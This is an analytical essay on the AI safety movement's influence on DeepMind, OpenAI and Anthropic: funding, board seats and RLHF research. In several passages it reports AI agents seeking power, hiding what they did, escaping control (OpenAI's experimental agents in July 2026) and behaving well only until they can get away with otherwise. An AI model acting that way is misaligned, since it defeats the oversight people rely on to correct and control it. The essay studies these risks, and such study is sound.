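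The defence is much stronger by the end of 2012. That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed how well a neural network could recognise everyday objects, then auctioned themselves. Google won at $44 million after Hinton stopped the sale with Baidu still bidding. Thiel declined to put more money into DeepMind, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. Hassabis and Legg could surely have found money in that market, so the early help probably gained them about two years. They used the time to hire unusually good researchers and to start on a system that learned to play Atari games by itself, which they later showed to Page. Even a head start that short may have decided which company led the field for the rest of the decade.

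### What survived the sale to Google

DeepMind's founders believed they were the right people to build AGI because they understood its dangers. The sale to Google, for about $650 million, is the best test of that belief, because they negotiated over safety when their bargaining power was at its peak.

DeepMind's founders set two conditions for selling the company. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these terms, according to Metz and colleagues. Google accepted them. Hodson reports that Google and DeepMind signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put an ethics board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. One of his sources described the agreement as solid legal protection.

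Musk chaired the board's meeting at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. Within four months, he and another guest, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were backing OpenAI as a rival. Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him. DeepMind spent the next three years in secret talks, known inside the company as Project Mario, trying to get some other form of independent oversight. The talks failed because Google wouldn't give outsiders a say over its proprietary technology. Mallaby found leaked documents from the talks.

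The condition against military use no longer holds either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* (2026) says that DeepMind now sells military technology to the government and calls the oversight plan "a complete failure".

Hassabis eventually told Mallaby that he had given up on formal safeguards and would instead try to be in the room when people made the big decisions. He did some good there. In 2023 he suggested that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hold an international summit on AI safety and invite China, which Sunak did. But this safeguard depended on one conscientious man keeping a senior job, and in August 2026 Fortune reported that Hassabis was stepping down as Google DeepMind's chief executive.

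DeepMind's founders cared about safety, had lawyers, and turned down a higher offer to get their terms, but they still couldn't make Google keep to them. This is the strongest evidence in the DeepMind episode for people who distrust the movement's strategy. It's also a fairly good argument for legislation, since Google could outlast a contract with its own subsidiary much more easily than it could outlast a statute.

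### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people could pursue almost any goal, and that most goals, pursued hard enough, would leave no room for humans. Yudkowsky had made similar arguments online for years, but Bostrom put them in a form that a busy executive would read. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

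Bostrom's book didn't tell anyone to start an AI company, but Musk and Altman also feared Google. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page told him that digital minds would compete with people for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk later said this was the last straw. A few weeks afterwards he had dinner with Altman and several AI researchers, which led to the creation of OpenAI.

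In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Both men also had less noble reasons. Mallaby stresses that Musk wanted to dominate the industry and resented losing DeepMind. The journalist Karen Hao suggests in *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical history of OpenAI, that Altman borrowed Musk's language about the dangers of AI to win him over. If she is right, the movement's warnings mattered to Altman less as a motive than as a way to persuade Musk.

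The pitch worked on Musk and on others. Early employees took large pay cuts to join OpenAI because they believed it was the responsible alternative. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), a commentary on a New Yorker investigation of Altman, Mowshowitz thinks that the claim to be the good guys may have been the key to recruiting people like Ilya Sutskever, and that it made the company much cheaper to launch. So even if Altman was insincere, the movement bears some responsibility. Its writers had persuaded talented people that AGI was possible and that the character of whoever built it mattered enormously, so a founder who said the right things could hire them for less pay.

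### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

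Critics of the movement like to quote this remark because Altman had firsthand knowledge, but he also had a stake in the matter. By 2023 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and it suited Altman to credit his fiercest critic with helping to bring the company about. The tweet reads at least partly as a tease.

The three claims in Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky are not equally credible. Metz and colleagues confirm that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, although his part was small. Altman is one of the few people who could know whether Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, and his emails and blog posts from 2015 show that he was reading the AI safety literature, or at least citing it. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI is hard to believe. Hinton and his students, who set off the bidding for AI researchers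 in 2012, surely did more, as did Altman himself, who released ChatGPT two months before he wrote the tweet.

Even without the superlative, the remark supports Ngo's charge that early warnings about AI led some people to found AI companies. Nobody in the movement intended this, but they may have had reason to expect it, since by 2010 Legg had accepted the warnings and decided to build AGI anyway.

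### Who objected at the time

Within a week of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Scott Alexander objected to its plan to share what it made. Musk and Altman had told an interviewer that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander imagined two researchers with the same published designs, a careful one who stops to work out how to control the system and a careless one who switches it on. If everyone has the designs, the most careless person in the world will be the first to use them. He granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because then the main danger would be one company hoarding it. But if AI improved very quickly and was hard to control, he thought openness could be disastrous.

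Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk, and that his co-founder Sutskever answered it in January 2016. Sutskever accepted that sharing everything could help an unscrupulous developer in the case Alexander described. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing was good for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup."

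OpenAI became less open, and by 2020 it was selling access to its best model while keeping the model itself private. The danger that Alexander emphasised therefore mostly didn't come from OpenAI, and the damage that critics now complain about came from competition between closed companies. Alexander was right to be alarmed, but partly for a reason that mostly didn't apply to OpenAI, so his case is a reason for caution about crediting early objectors with foresight.

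In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that people in the movement made very few public challenges to the AI companies before ChatGPT, and that Alexander's essay was the most notable. The essay evidently didn't persuade Open Philanthropy, which made its grant to OpenAI in 2017.

Yudkowsky gave a much harsher verdict in 2021, writing that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought a spirit of cooperation had begun to form among AI developers, and that Musk destroyed it by making the issue who would own the technology.

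Mallaby's history partly supports Yudkowsky. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, something like the Manhattan Project, and OpenAI's founding ended that hope. But the project would have belonged to Google, which later refused outside oversight for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. The cooperation that Yudkowsky regrets losing was probably more fragile than he thinks. His account also blames Musk and the founding of OpenAI in 2015, but omits that Yudkowsky himself helped DeepMind get started in 2010.

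### Whether the race was inevitable

If rival companies were bound to race towards AGI, the movement's actions in these years did little good or harm. The two recent histories support different conclusions about whether the race was inevitable.

Mallaby leans towards seeing the AI race as inevitable. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI developers are in a "race dynamic from which people can't escape", and that Hassabis resigning to become a physics professor wouldn't have improved matters. But when Mounk asked whether our fate now depends on the technology's own tendencies, Mallaby said no, because governments can still require safety testing and pay for alignment research.

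Hao thinks very little of this was inevitable. She attributes AI's current dependence on enormous amounts of data and computing power to many choices by a small number of people, and says OpenAI's leaders made several of the most important ones. She thinks the industry might have looked quite different if they had chosen differently.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Mallaby is mostly asking whether several companies would have competed to build AGI, while Hao is asking why they built it in this way and at this speed. Perhaps some race was always going to happen, but not necessarily this one. Where the two do conflict, Mallaby's own evidence seems to favour Hao. The LessWrong *Book review* points out that he spends many pages showing how Musk and Altman set off the race for personal reasons, which is odd support for the claim that nobody could have prevented it. One of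 the events he describes is a quarrel at a birthday party, which could easily not have happened.

Altman was sure that nobody could stop AI, so in his email to Musk he proposed another company to build it. That company made the race harder to stop. People who believe a race is inevitable tend to join it, which makes their belief look correct.

Some opponents of regulation say both that the movement started the AI race and that the race is inevitable, so no law can slow it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if an introduction and a book could change the course of AI, a statute presumably could too. The movement's defenders can more easily reconcile their position. They can say that an investor or founder who holds back alone leaves the field to others, while a law restrains everyone at once. Mallaby came to this view after watching Hassabis try nearly everything else.

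## The $30 million grant to OpenAI and the board seat

Most of the money that started DeepMind and OpenAI came from people the movement had influenced, but in March 2017 the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million itself. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Because Open Philanthropy published its reasons, this is the easiest of the disputed decisions to judge by what people knew at the time.

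### What Open Philanthropy thought it was buying

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked (Open Philanthropy 2017). Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

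Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It also thought supporting OpenAI would probably do some good even without the partnership, so it evidently didn't see a richer OpenAI as a drawback.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was an excellent forecast, but it doesn't settle whether $30 million and a board seat were a sensible response.

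In a talk that June, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky described his general approach as "hits-based giving." He compared it to venture capital because nine grants in ten could achieve nothing if the tenth did enough good to make up for them. By that standard, one failed grant is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. But the comparison leaves out the risk of harm, since a venture capitalist whose bet fails loses only money, while a grant to an AI developer can leave the world worse off than if nobody had made it.

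Karnofsky also told the audience that internal proposals had to explain how a grant might go wrong. The internal proposal for OpenAI may have done so, but the public explanation contains no list of what might go wrong and no discussion of whether helping OpenAI might speed up a race. Open Philanthropy said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the grant's size.

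The same page disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were Karnofsky's housemates, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers in identifying OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's president, gave final approval to grants.

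Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this. Disclosure lets outsiders discount a judgment, but it doesn't make the judgment more independent. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. Their position was more of a problem for judging how far Open Philanthropy should trust OpenAI's leaders, whom it described as "highly value-aligned with us".

### Hoffman's objections

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion when it launched. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was about 3 percent of that, and some people thought it was a bargain for a board seat. Ben Hoffman disagreed, arguing soon after the grant that if OpenAI was giving up the seat so cheaply, it must be getting something besides money. He thought it was getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a serious AI safety project.

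The 3 percent figure makes the grant look smaller than it was, because it compares the grant with money pledged to OpenAI, not money OpenAI had received. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending that year was around $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have paid for nearly a third of that.

Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) made a broader case that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence. If the research was relevant, a second strong laboratory would take away DeepMind's comfortable lead, and with it the time to check for dangers before going ahead. If it wasn't, OpenAI was taking money, attention and talent from groups that worked directly on aligning superintelligence. Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was irrelevant, and said he wouldn't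 be surprised if he changed his mind about a lot of this.

Readers replied that OpenAI and DeepMind had other competitors. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader argued that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more to provoke an arms race, especially in Asia. These are good answers to the claim that OpenAI created the race, but a weaker defence of funding OpenAI's part in it.

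Another reader said OpenAI had already given up its original commitment to openness, largely thanks to employees who worried about AI safety and now to Karnofsky. It is doubtful that Karnofsky deserves credit, because more than a year before he joined the board, Sutskever and Musk had agreed that OpenAI should become less open.

Hoffman's worry about money going to the wrong place has held up less well. He pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other AI safety organisations combined. But the grant did not come at MIRI's expense. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, a large increase on the $500,000 that MIRI received in 2016. MIRI still received only an eighth as much as OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's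 research that were unrelated to OpenAI.

The race turned out to be the more serious worry, though Hoffman had considered it the less likely of his two cases. By September 2026, OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, as Christiano noted in his statement on joining the board.

### Whether the money made a difference

The best-informed defence of the grant comes from someone on the Effective Altruism Forum who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. On this account, Altman roughly felt that he would love Open Philanthropy to join but would be fine if it didn't. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run out of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat sooner than 2019, though the original donors might have given more instead. The defender put the chance that OpenAI would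 not have started without the grant at effectively zero, which is right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old.

A critic replied that frontier research is a gamble and that more money buys more attempts. He imagined OpenAI drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with each draw having a 1 percent chance of producing a very impressive model. With those invented numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and about a 26 percent chance of at least one success. If OpenAI already had $100 million to spend, the extra 30 draws would raise its chance from about 63 percent to about 73 percent.

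The defender, who had sat on the board of an AI research company called Vicarious, thought the urn was a bad analogy. OpenAI didn't need a spectacular result to raise more money, because investors had funded Vicarious based on a good story and much smaller achievements. This seems right for a laboratory with OpenAI's staff and backers. The grant probably brought some research forward, but it is unlikely to have decided whether OpenAI survived.

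This defence strengthens Hoffman's first objection, because if Altman didn't need the money, the endorsement was worth relatively more to him. Later critics say the endorsement made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged effective altruists to work there. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that such people had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, which would make their labour far more important than $30 million. But the participant thought the grant had brought in only a few of them. Amodei and Christiano, for example, were already at OpenAI.

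Karnofsky's effect on what OpenAI did is harder to establish. His defender says that he made time for safety and governance concerns and got the other leaders to do the same, but also that one director's influence is very hard to measure. Board meetings are private, so outsiders can't check this account.

Some defenders pointed instead to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over four years. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 supply would be a tiny share of its supply in 2027. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use it. Karnofsky had left the board two years before the promise, so he probably deserves little credit for it.

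Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but said this wasn't "the only consideration". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He didn't count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

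That interview may be the closest thing to a public retrospective on the grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one before any renewal. It listed questions it would ask, including whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It doesn't seem to have published any answers.

Open Philanthropy's silence about the results is easier to criticise than the grant. A funder that makes risky bets will make some bad ones, and outsiders can forgive those more readily if it tells them afterwards what happened. Open Philanthropy said publicly what its decision depended on, which is half of what Richard Ngo now asks of people who make big decisions, but it left others to argue about whether its expectations had come true.

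### How the seat was lost

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest, as Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. The personal ties that had made the partnership with OpenAI easier also complicated his position at Open Philanthropy. When he left his job there, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the organisation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company.

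Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Some people have speculated that he recommended her as his replacement. By one observer's count, people who took AI safety seriously held about half the board seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later, after Toner and others had tried to dismiss Altman.

The same observer thought $30 million still wasn't a bad price for a say in what became the leading AI company. In his view, "the thing that killed all value of this deal was losing the board seat", and he was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it.

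It isn't clear that Open Philanthropy had any means of keeping the board seat. Its 2017 explanation of the grant mentions no right to choose Karnofsky's successor, and he later described the seat as lasting for "a few years". The three-year grant ended in 2020. After that, the movement's influence on the board depended on who happened to be a director and whether they could stay.

The temporary board seat fitted badly with Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI in case transformative AI arrived within 20 years, by 2037. It got a few years of access at the start, when OpenAI was a small research nonprofit and had the least power to do harm. A longer right to appoint a director might have been impossible to get, or might have failed anyway, as Google's contract with DeepMind did. But anyone could have noticed the mismatch in 2017 without foreseeing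 ChatGPT or Anthropic, so it seems a better criticism of the grant than most of those that rely on what OpenAI later became.

### Fowler's argument for disqualification

Writing on LessWrong in 2024, Stephen Fowler argued that anyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He thought it was increasingly clear that OpenAI wasn't giving safety proper priority over capabilities, and he considered this the default outcome because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. He also argued that people who face no consequences for terrible decisions have no stake in making good ones. He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and suggested that objective third parties might need to re-examine every major decision they had taken part in.

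If people had acted on this, it would have mattered immediately, because that year Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models.

Several readers replied that the grant was meant to influence OpenAI, and that Fowler had to show it was obviously a bad idea in 2017. Fowler accepted that his first version could mislead people about the grant's purpose. He said the grant was still bad because it had achieved little in governance, made OpenAI look more respectable, and given money to people whose stated aim was to build AGI. He estimated that the money could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at 2017 costs.

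One reply was based on the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. For a few days, there was a real chance he would stay out, according to prediction markets. If he had, Fowler would presumably not have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. A decision made in 2017 can't have been obviously foolish if its success was still uncertain six years later.

That reply is a good objection to the word "obviously", but it only slightly weakens Fowler's second premise. In 2017 anybody could have predicted that a company on the way to enormous profits would come under pressure to weaken its safety commitments. One reader objected that the premise was about private companies, and that OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it got the grant. Fowler answered that nonprofits also pursue wealth and power, and he was right on this point.

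Other readers worried about the incentives that Fowler's rule would create. If a decision that turns out badly ends a career, leaders will avoid risks worth taking. They will also prefer to do nothing, because people seldom notice the harm done by not making a grant. One reader suggested that the movement copy software engineers, who investigate failures without blaming individuals so that people are honest about what went wrong. Someone objected that this works when a manager investigates the staff, but nobody in the movement has authority over a person like Karnofsky. That objection seems correct, and it helps explain why the promised review never became public.

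The most useful suggestion was to look at how leaders treated people who disagreed with them. A leader who admits a decision is a close call and turns out to be wrong deserves more patience than one who used his influence to silence critics. Open Philanthropy did fairly well on this before the grant and worse afterwards, when it had results to report. Before the grant, it listed Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, said it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, and expected more disagreements.

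Fowler's conclusion goes much too far. Fowler holds Karnofsky, who ran the funder and took the board seat, and Christiano, who advised the funder, equally responsible, and gives this one decision more weight than everything else either man has done. A narrower, more defensible lesson is that people shouldn't approve large grants to their housemates' employer, even if they mean well and openly disclose the connection.

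### Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano made a similar bet himself, bringing OpenAI his reputation as one of the most respected researchers in alignment rather than money.

Christiano's reasons were more urgent than Karnofsky's had been. He argued that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement will produce more and better automated researchers. Algorithms could then progress more in six months than in the past decade, and he expected this to lead to superintelligence. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. Reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need national and international coordination, but he believed developers could do a lot alone, including slowing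 down. He was encouraged by how seriously OpenAI's board and leadership took the problem.

Christiano has stronger formal powers than Karnofsky apparently had. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives the Safety and Security Committee the authority to require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The OpenAI Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority. The Foundation's board can also replace the company's directors at any time.

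It is unclear whether the committee would use these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had made no public comment on the recent escapes by OpenAI's agents, according to Dmytro Syzov's September 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Much of the danger Christiano describes would also come before any release, while OpenAI was training a model or using it internally to do research. The agents that escaped in July were experimental and still being tested, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them.

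The appointment also deprived the government of Christiano's help with testing models, a loss that the argument about OpenAI mostly left out. He was still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Testing models is among the main things the movement asks the government to do.

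### Ngo's objection

Ngo was "sad and disappointed". He wrote that working with OpenAI had led AI safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He thought that the movement's most important task was to understand how AI companies had captured it, and that this required people willing to say plainly what those companies were doing. He interpreted Christiano's decision as a commitment not to do so. Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, because he considered Christiano's outlook the biggest single influence on its strategy.

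When Ngo left OpenAI in 2024, he told colleagues that he had found it increasingly hard to help make AGI "go well", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

The strongest evidence for his view was an agreement Christiano had signed. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. They could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign or broke it. After this became public in 2024, OpenAI promised to release former staff, though *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether every prominent safety researcher had been told. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, compiled that year, listed Christiano among the people who might still be bound. He was then the official in charge of AI safety at the institute that was supposed to test OpenAI's models.

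After Christiano joined the board, readers on LessWrong asked him about the standard agreement. He confirmed that he had signed it and had never addressed it publicly, and he gave a timeline and an analysis of the causes. He said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none, and he disputed some critics' account of what the agreement meant. One reader who had cited the matter as evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle found the reply reasonable.

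Because he had no shares, OpenAI had much less to threaten him with. It's still bad that the public didn't learn until 2026 that a senior official in AI testing had once promised not to disparage one of the companies involved. People who relied on his judgment about OpenAI, including funders, should have known about the promise. He may have been candid with them in private, but the movement doesn't accept that kind of assurance from AI companies.

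### Public voice and inside influence

The main defence of Christiano's choice was that the movement needs a division of labour, with some thoughtful people joining powerful institutions to talk sense to them, even if they have to say less in public, while others stay independent. A reader who liked Christiano's work objected that independent writers with similar views and comparable skill were hard to find. He also found it strange that everyone accepted having to choose between speaking publicly and having influence as normal.

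So far Christiano has spoken more freely than either side expected. In November he gave three public lectures and then a long interview to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, in which he spoke as a private citizen. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms because, until they can protect their secrets, China could steal a superintelligence during its development. Constantin reports that he criticised OpenAI by name. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can.

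This counts against Ngo's prediction, though perhaps not decisively. Weak security is easier for a director to criticise than his colleagues' honesty, and Ngo was asking for candour about the companies' conduct. Christiano did hold something back in the interview. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he didn't say what anyone's position was.

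Christiano's influence inside OpenAI is as hard to observe as Karnofsky's was. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a good standard for directors too. But he didn't say in his statement what he expects to change at OpenAI, by when, or what would make him resign. Open Philanthropy at least published the questions it meant to ask after three years. Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, so he may have much less time to find out whether the seat was worth taking.

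## Safety research that helped build commercial chatbots

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, a method Christiano had helped develop there. RLHF is central to Ngo's charge that alignment researchers did much of the AI companies' capabilities work. If he is right, the movement contributed far more to the AI race through its members' work than through its funding.

### How RLHF works and why safety researchers wanted it

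A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it good at continuing a document, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. Given a question, it may simply add more questions, because plenty of web pages are lists of questions. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and paid workers called labellers say which they prefer.
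2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' preferences. It can then score far more answers than people could ever read.
3. The engineers train the language model to write answers that score well.

Before RLHF, engineers usually train the language model to imitate good answers that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The dispute over RLHF's commercial importance is mostly about how good a chatbot engineers could have built with supervised fine-tuning alone.

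Safety researchers wanted RLHF because nobody can write a formula for good behaviour by hand, and *Compendium of problems with RLHF* begins with this difficulty. Even a backflip is hard to define in code, though anyone can recognise one.

Christiano gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's judgments of its actions. He expected this to cause problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods, such as amplification, which combines many AI assistants to help people with tasks they couldn't manage alone. His colleague Geoffrey Irving preferred debate, in which AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

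But these methods also required a model to learn from expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought was impractical. So he set out to show that the basic version worked. He considered simulating the feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

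The first RLHF systems learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, but a prototype he built in 2017 with his colleague Alec Radford wasn't promising enough to pursue. Irving's team got the method to work on them in 2019, around the time OpenAI built GPT-2. Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

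Amodei led the push for stronger models. In 2019 he told Karen Hao that he wanted one good enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the expansion of GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics chips, and Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Researchers did need better language models to test RLHF on, but someone who cared only about capabilities would also have asked for better models.

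Critics sometimes blame the whole safety team for this. Mallaby names Christiano, Irving and Amodei as supporters of the scaling he calls the "starting gun" of the AI race. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes Christiano opposed it inside the company.

Ngo retracted one of his claims about Amodei. He had originally written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. One reader produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

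When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over his team and improved RLHF until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman's safety argument as roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. The argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Another OpenAI researcher says he told them at the time that it was obviously a bad argument.

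A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF training but left out the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained users faster than any previous consumer product.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind took little notice of OpenAI's first language models. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an AI would need a body, real or simulated. One team spent a while on a virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other.

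Irving changed DeepMind's direction, according to Mallaby. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he did tell them that they had better catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too easy to work, but he said afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

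Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach of training agents by reward in simulated worlds. Ngo doubts they meant it, because anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. This seems too harsh, since someone could reasonably worry more about an agent that learns everything from reward than about one that learns mostly from human writing and gets some training by reward at the end.

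Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described training an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and called this tackling alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no such assistant to make safe, so it had to invent one. He thinks the "helpful" part merged alignment with capabilities. An essay in Reboot, written from outside the movement, similarly complains that alignment researchers were really solving the old problem of building a product people would pay for.

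RLHF was meant to be a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, and Ngo says that the next step more or less never came. Anthropic gave more and more of the checking to AI models, which its supporters would call the next step. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, which sets out Anthropic's approach, treats RLHF as a baseline for more robust methods, such as constitutional AI, in which feedback from a model replaces much of the feedback from human labellers. It also says that many alignment techniques work only on large models. If that is true, safety researchers have to work with large models, but a company that trains them for research will also be able to sell them.

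The same few people appear throughout this history. Irving took what he had learned at OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei took it to Anthropic. Researchers at each company could say that someone else would build a chatbot if they didn't, but that person was often a former colleague with the same worries. Google was one exception. By early 2022 it had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF, so chatbots were probably coming anyway, but the safety researchers seem to have made them arrive sooner and work better.

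### Christiano and Habryka on what RLHF cost

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. His main argument was that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. He also thought RLHF wasn't very important commercially, and that companies would certainly have developed it once it became important. He compared refusing to make AI do what people want, in the hope of slowing it down, to lobbying to keep the tax code annoying so that voters would oppose new taxes.

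Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this. As far as he could see, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and they had defended the research by saying it wouldn't. He doubted that other companies would soon have done the same, since apart from OpenAI only Anthropic had set up RLHF, with many of the same people. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving had also come from OpenAI, so the omission hardly weakens his point.

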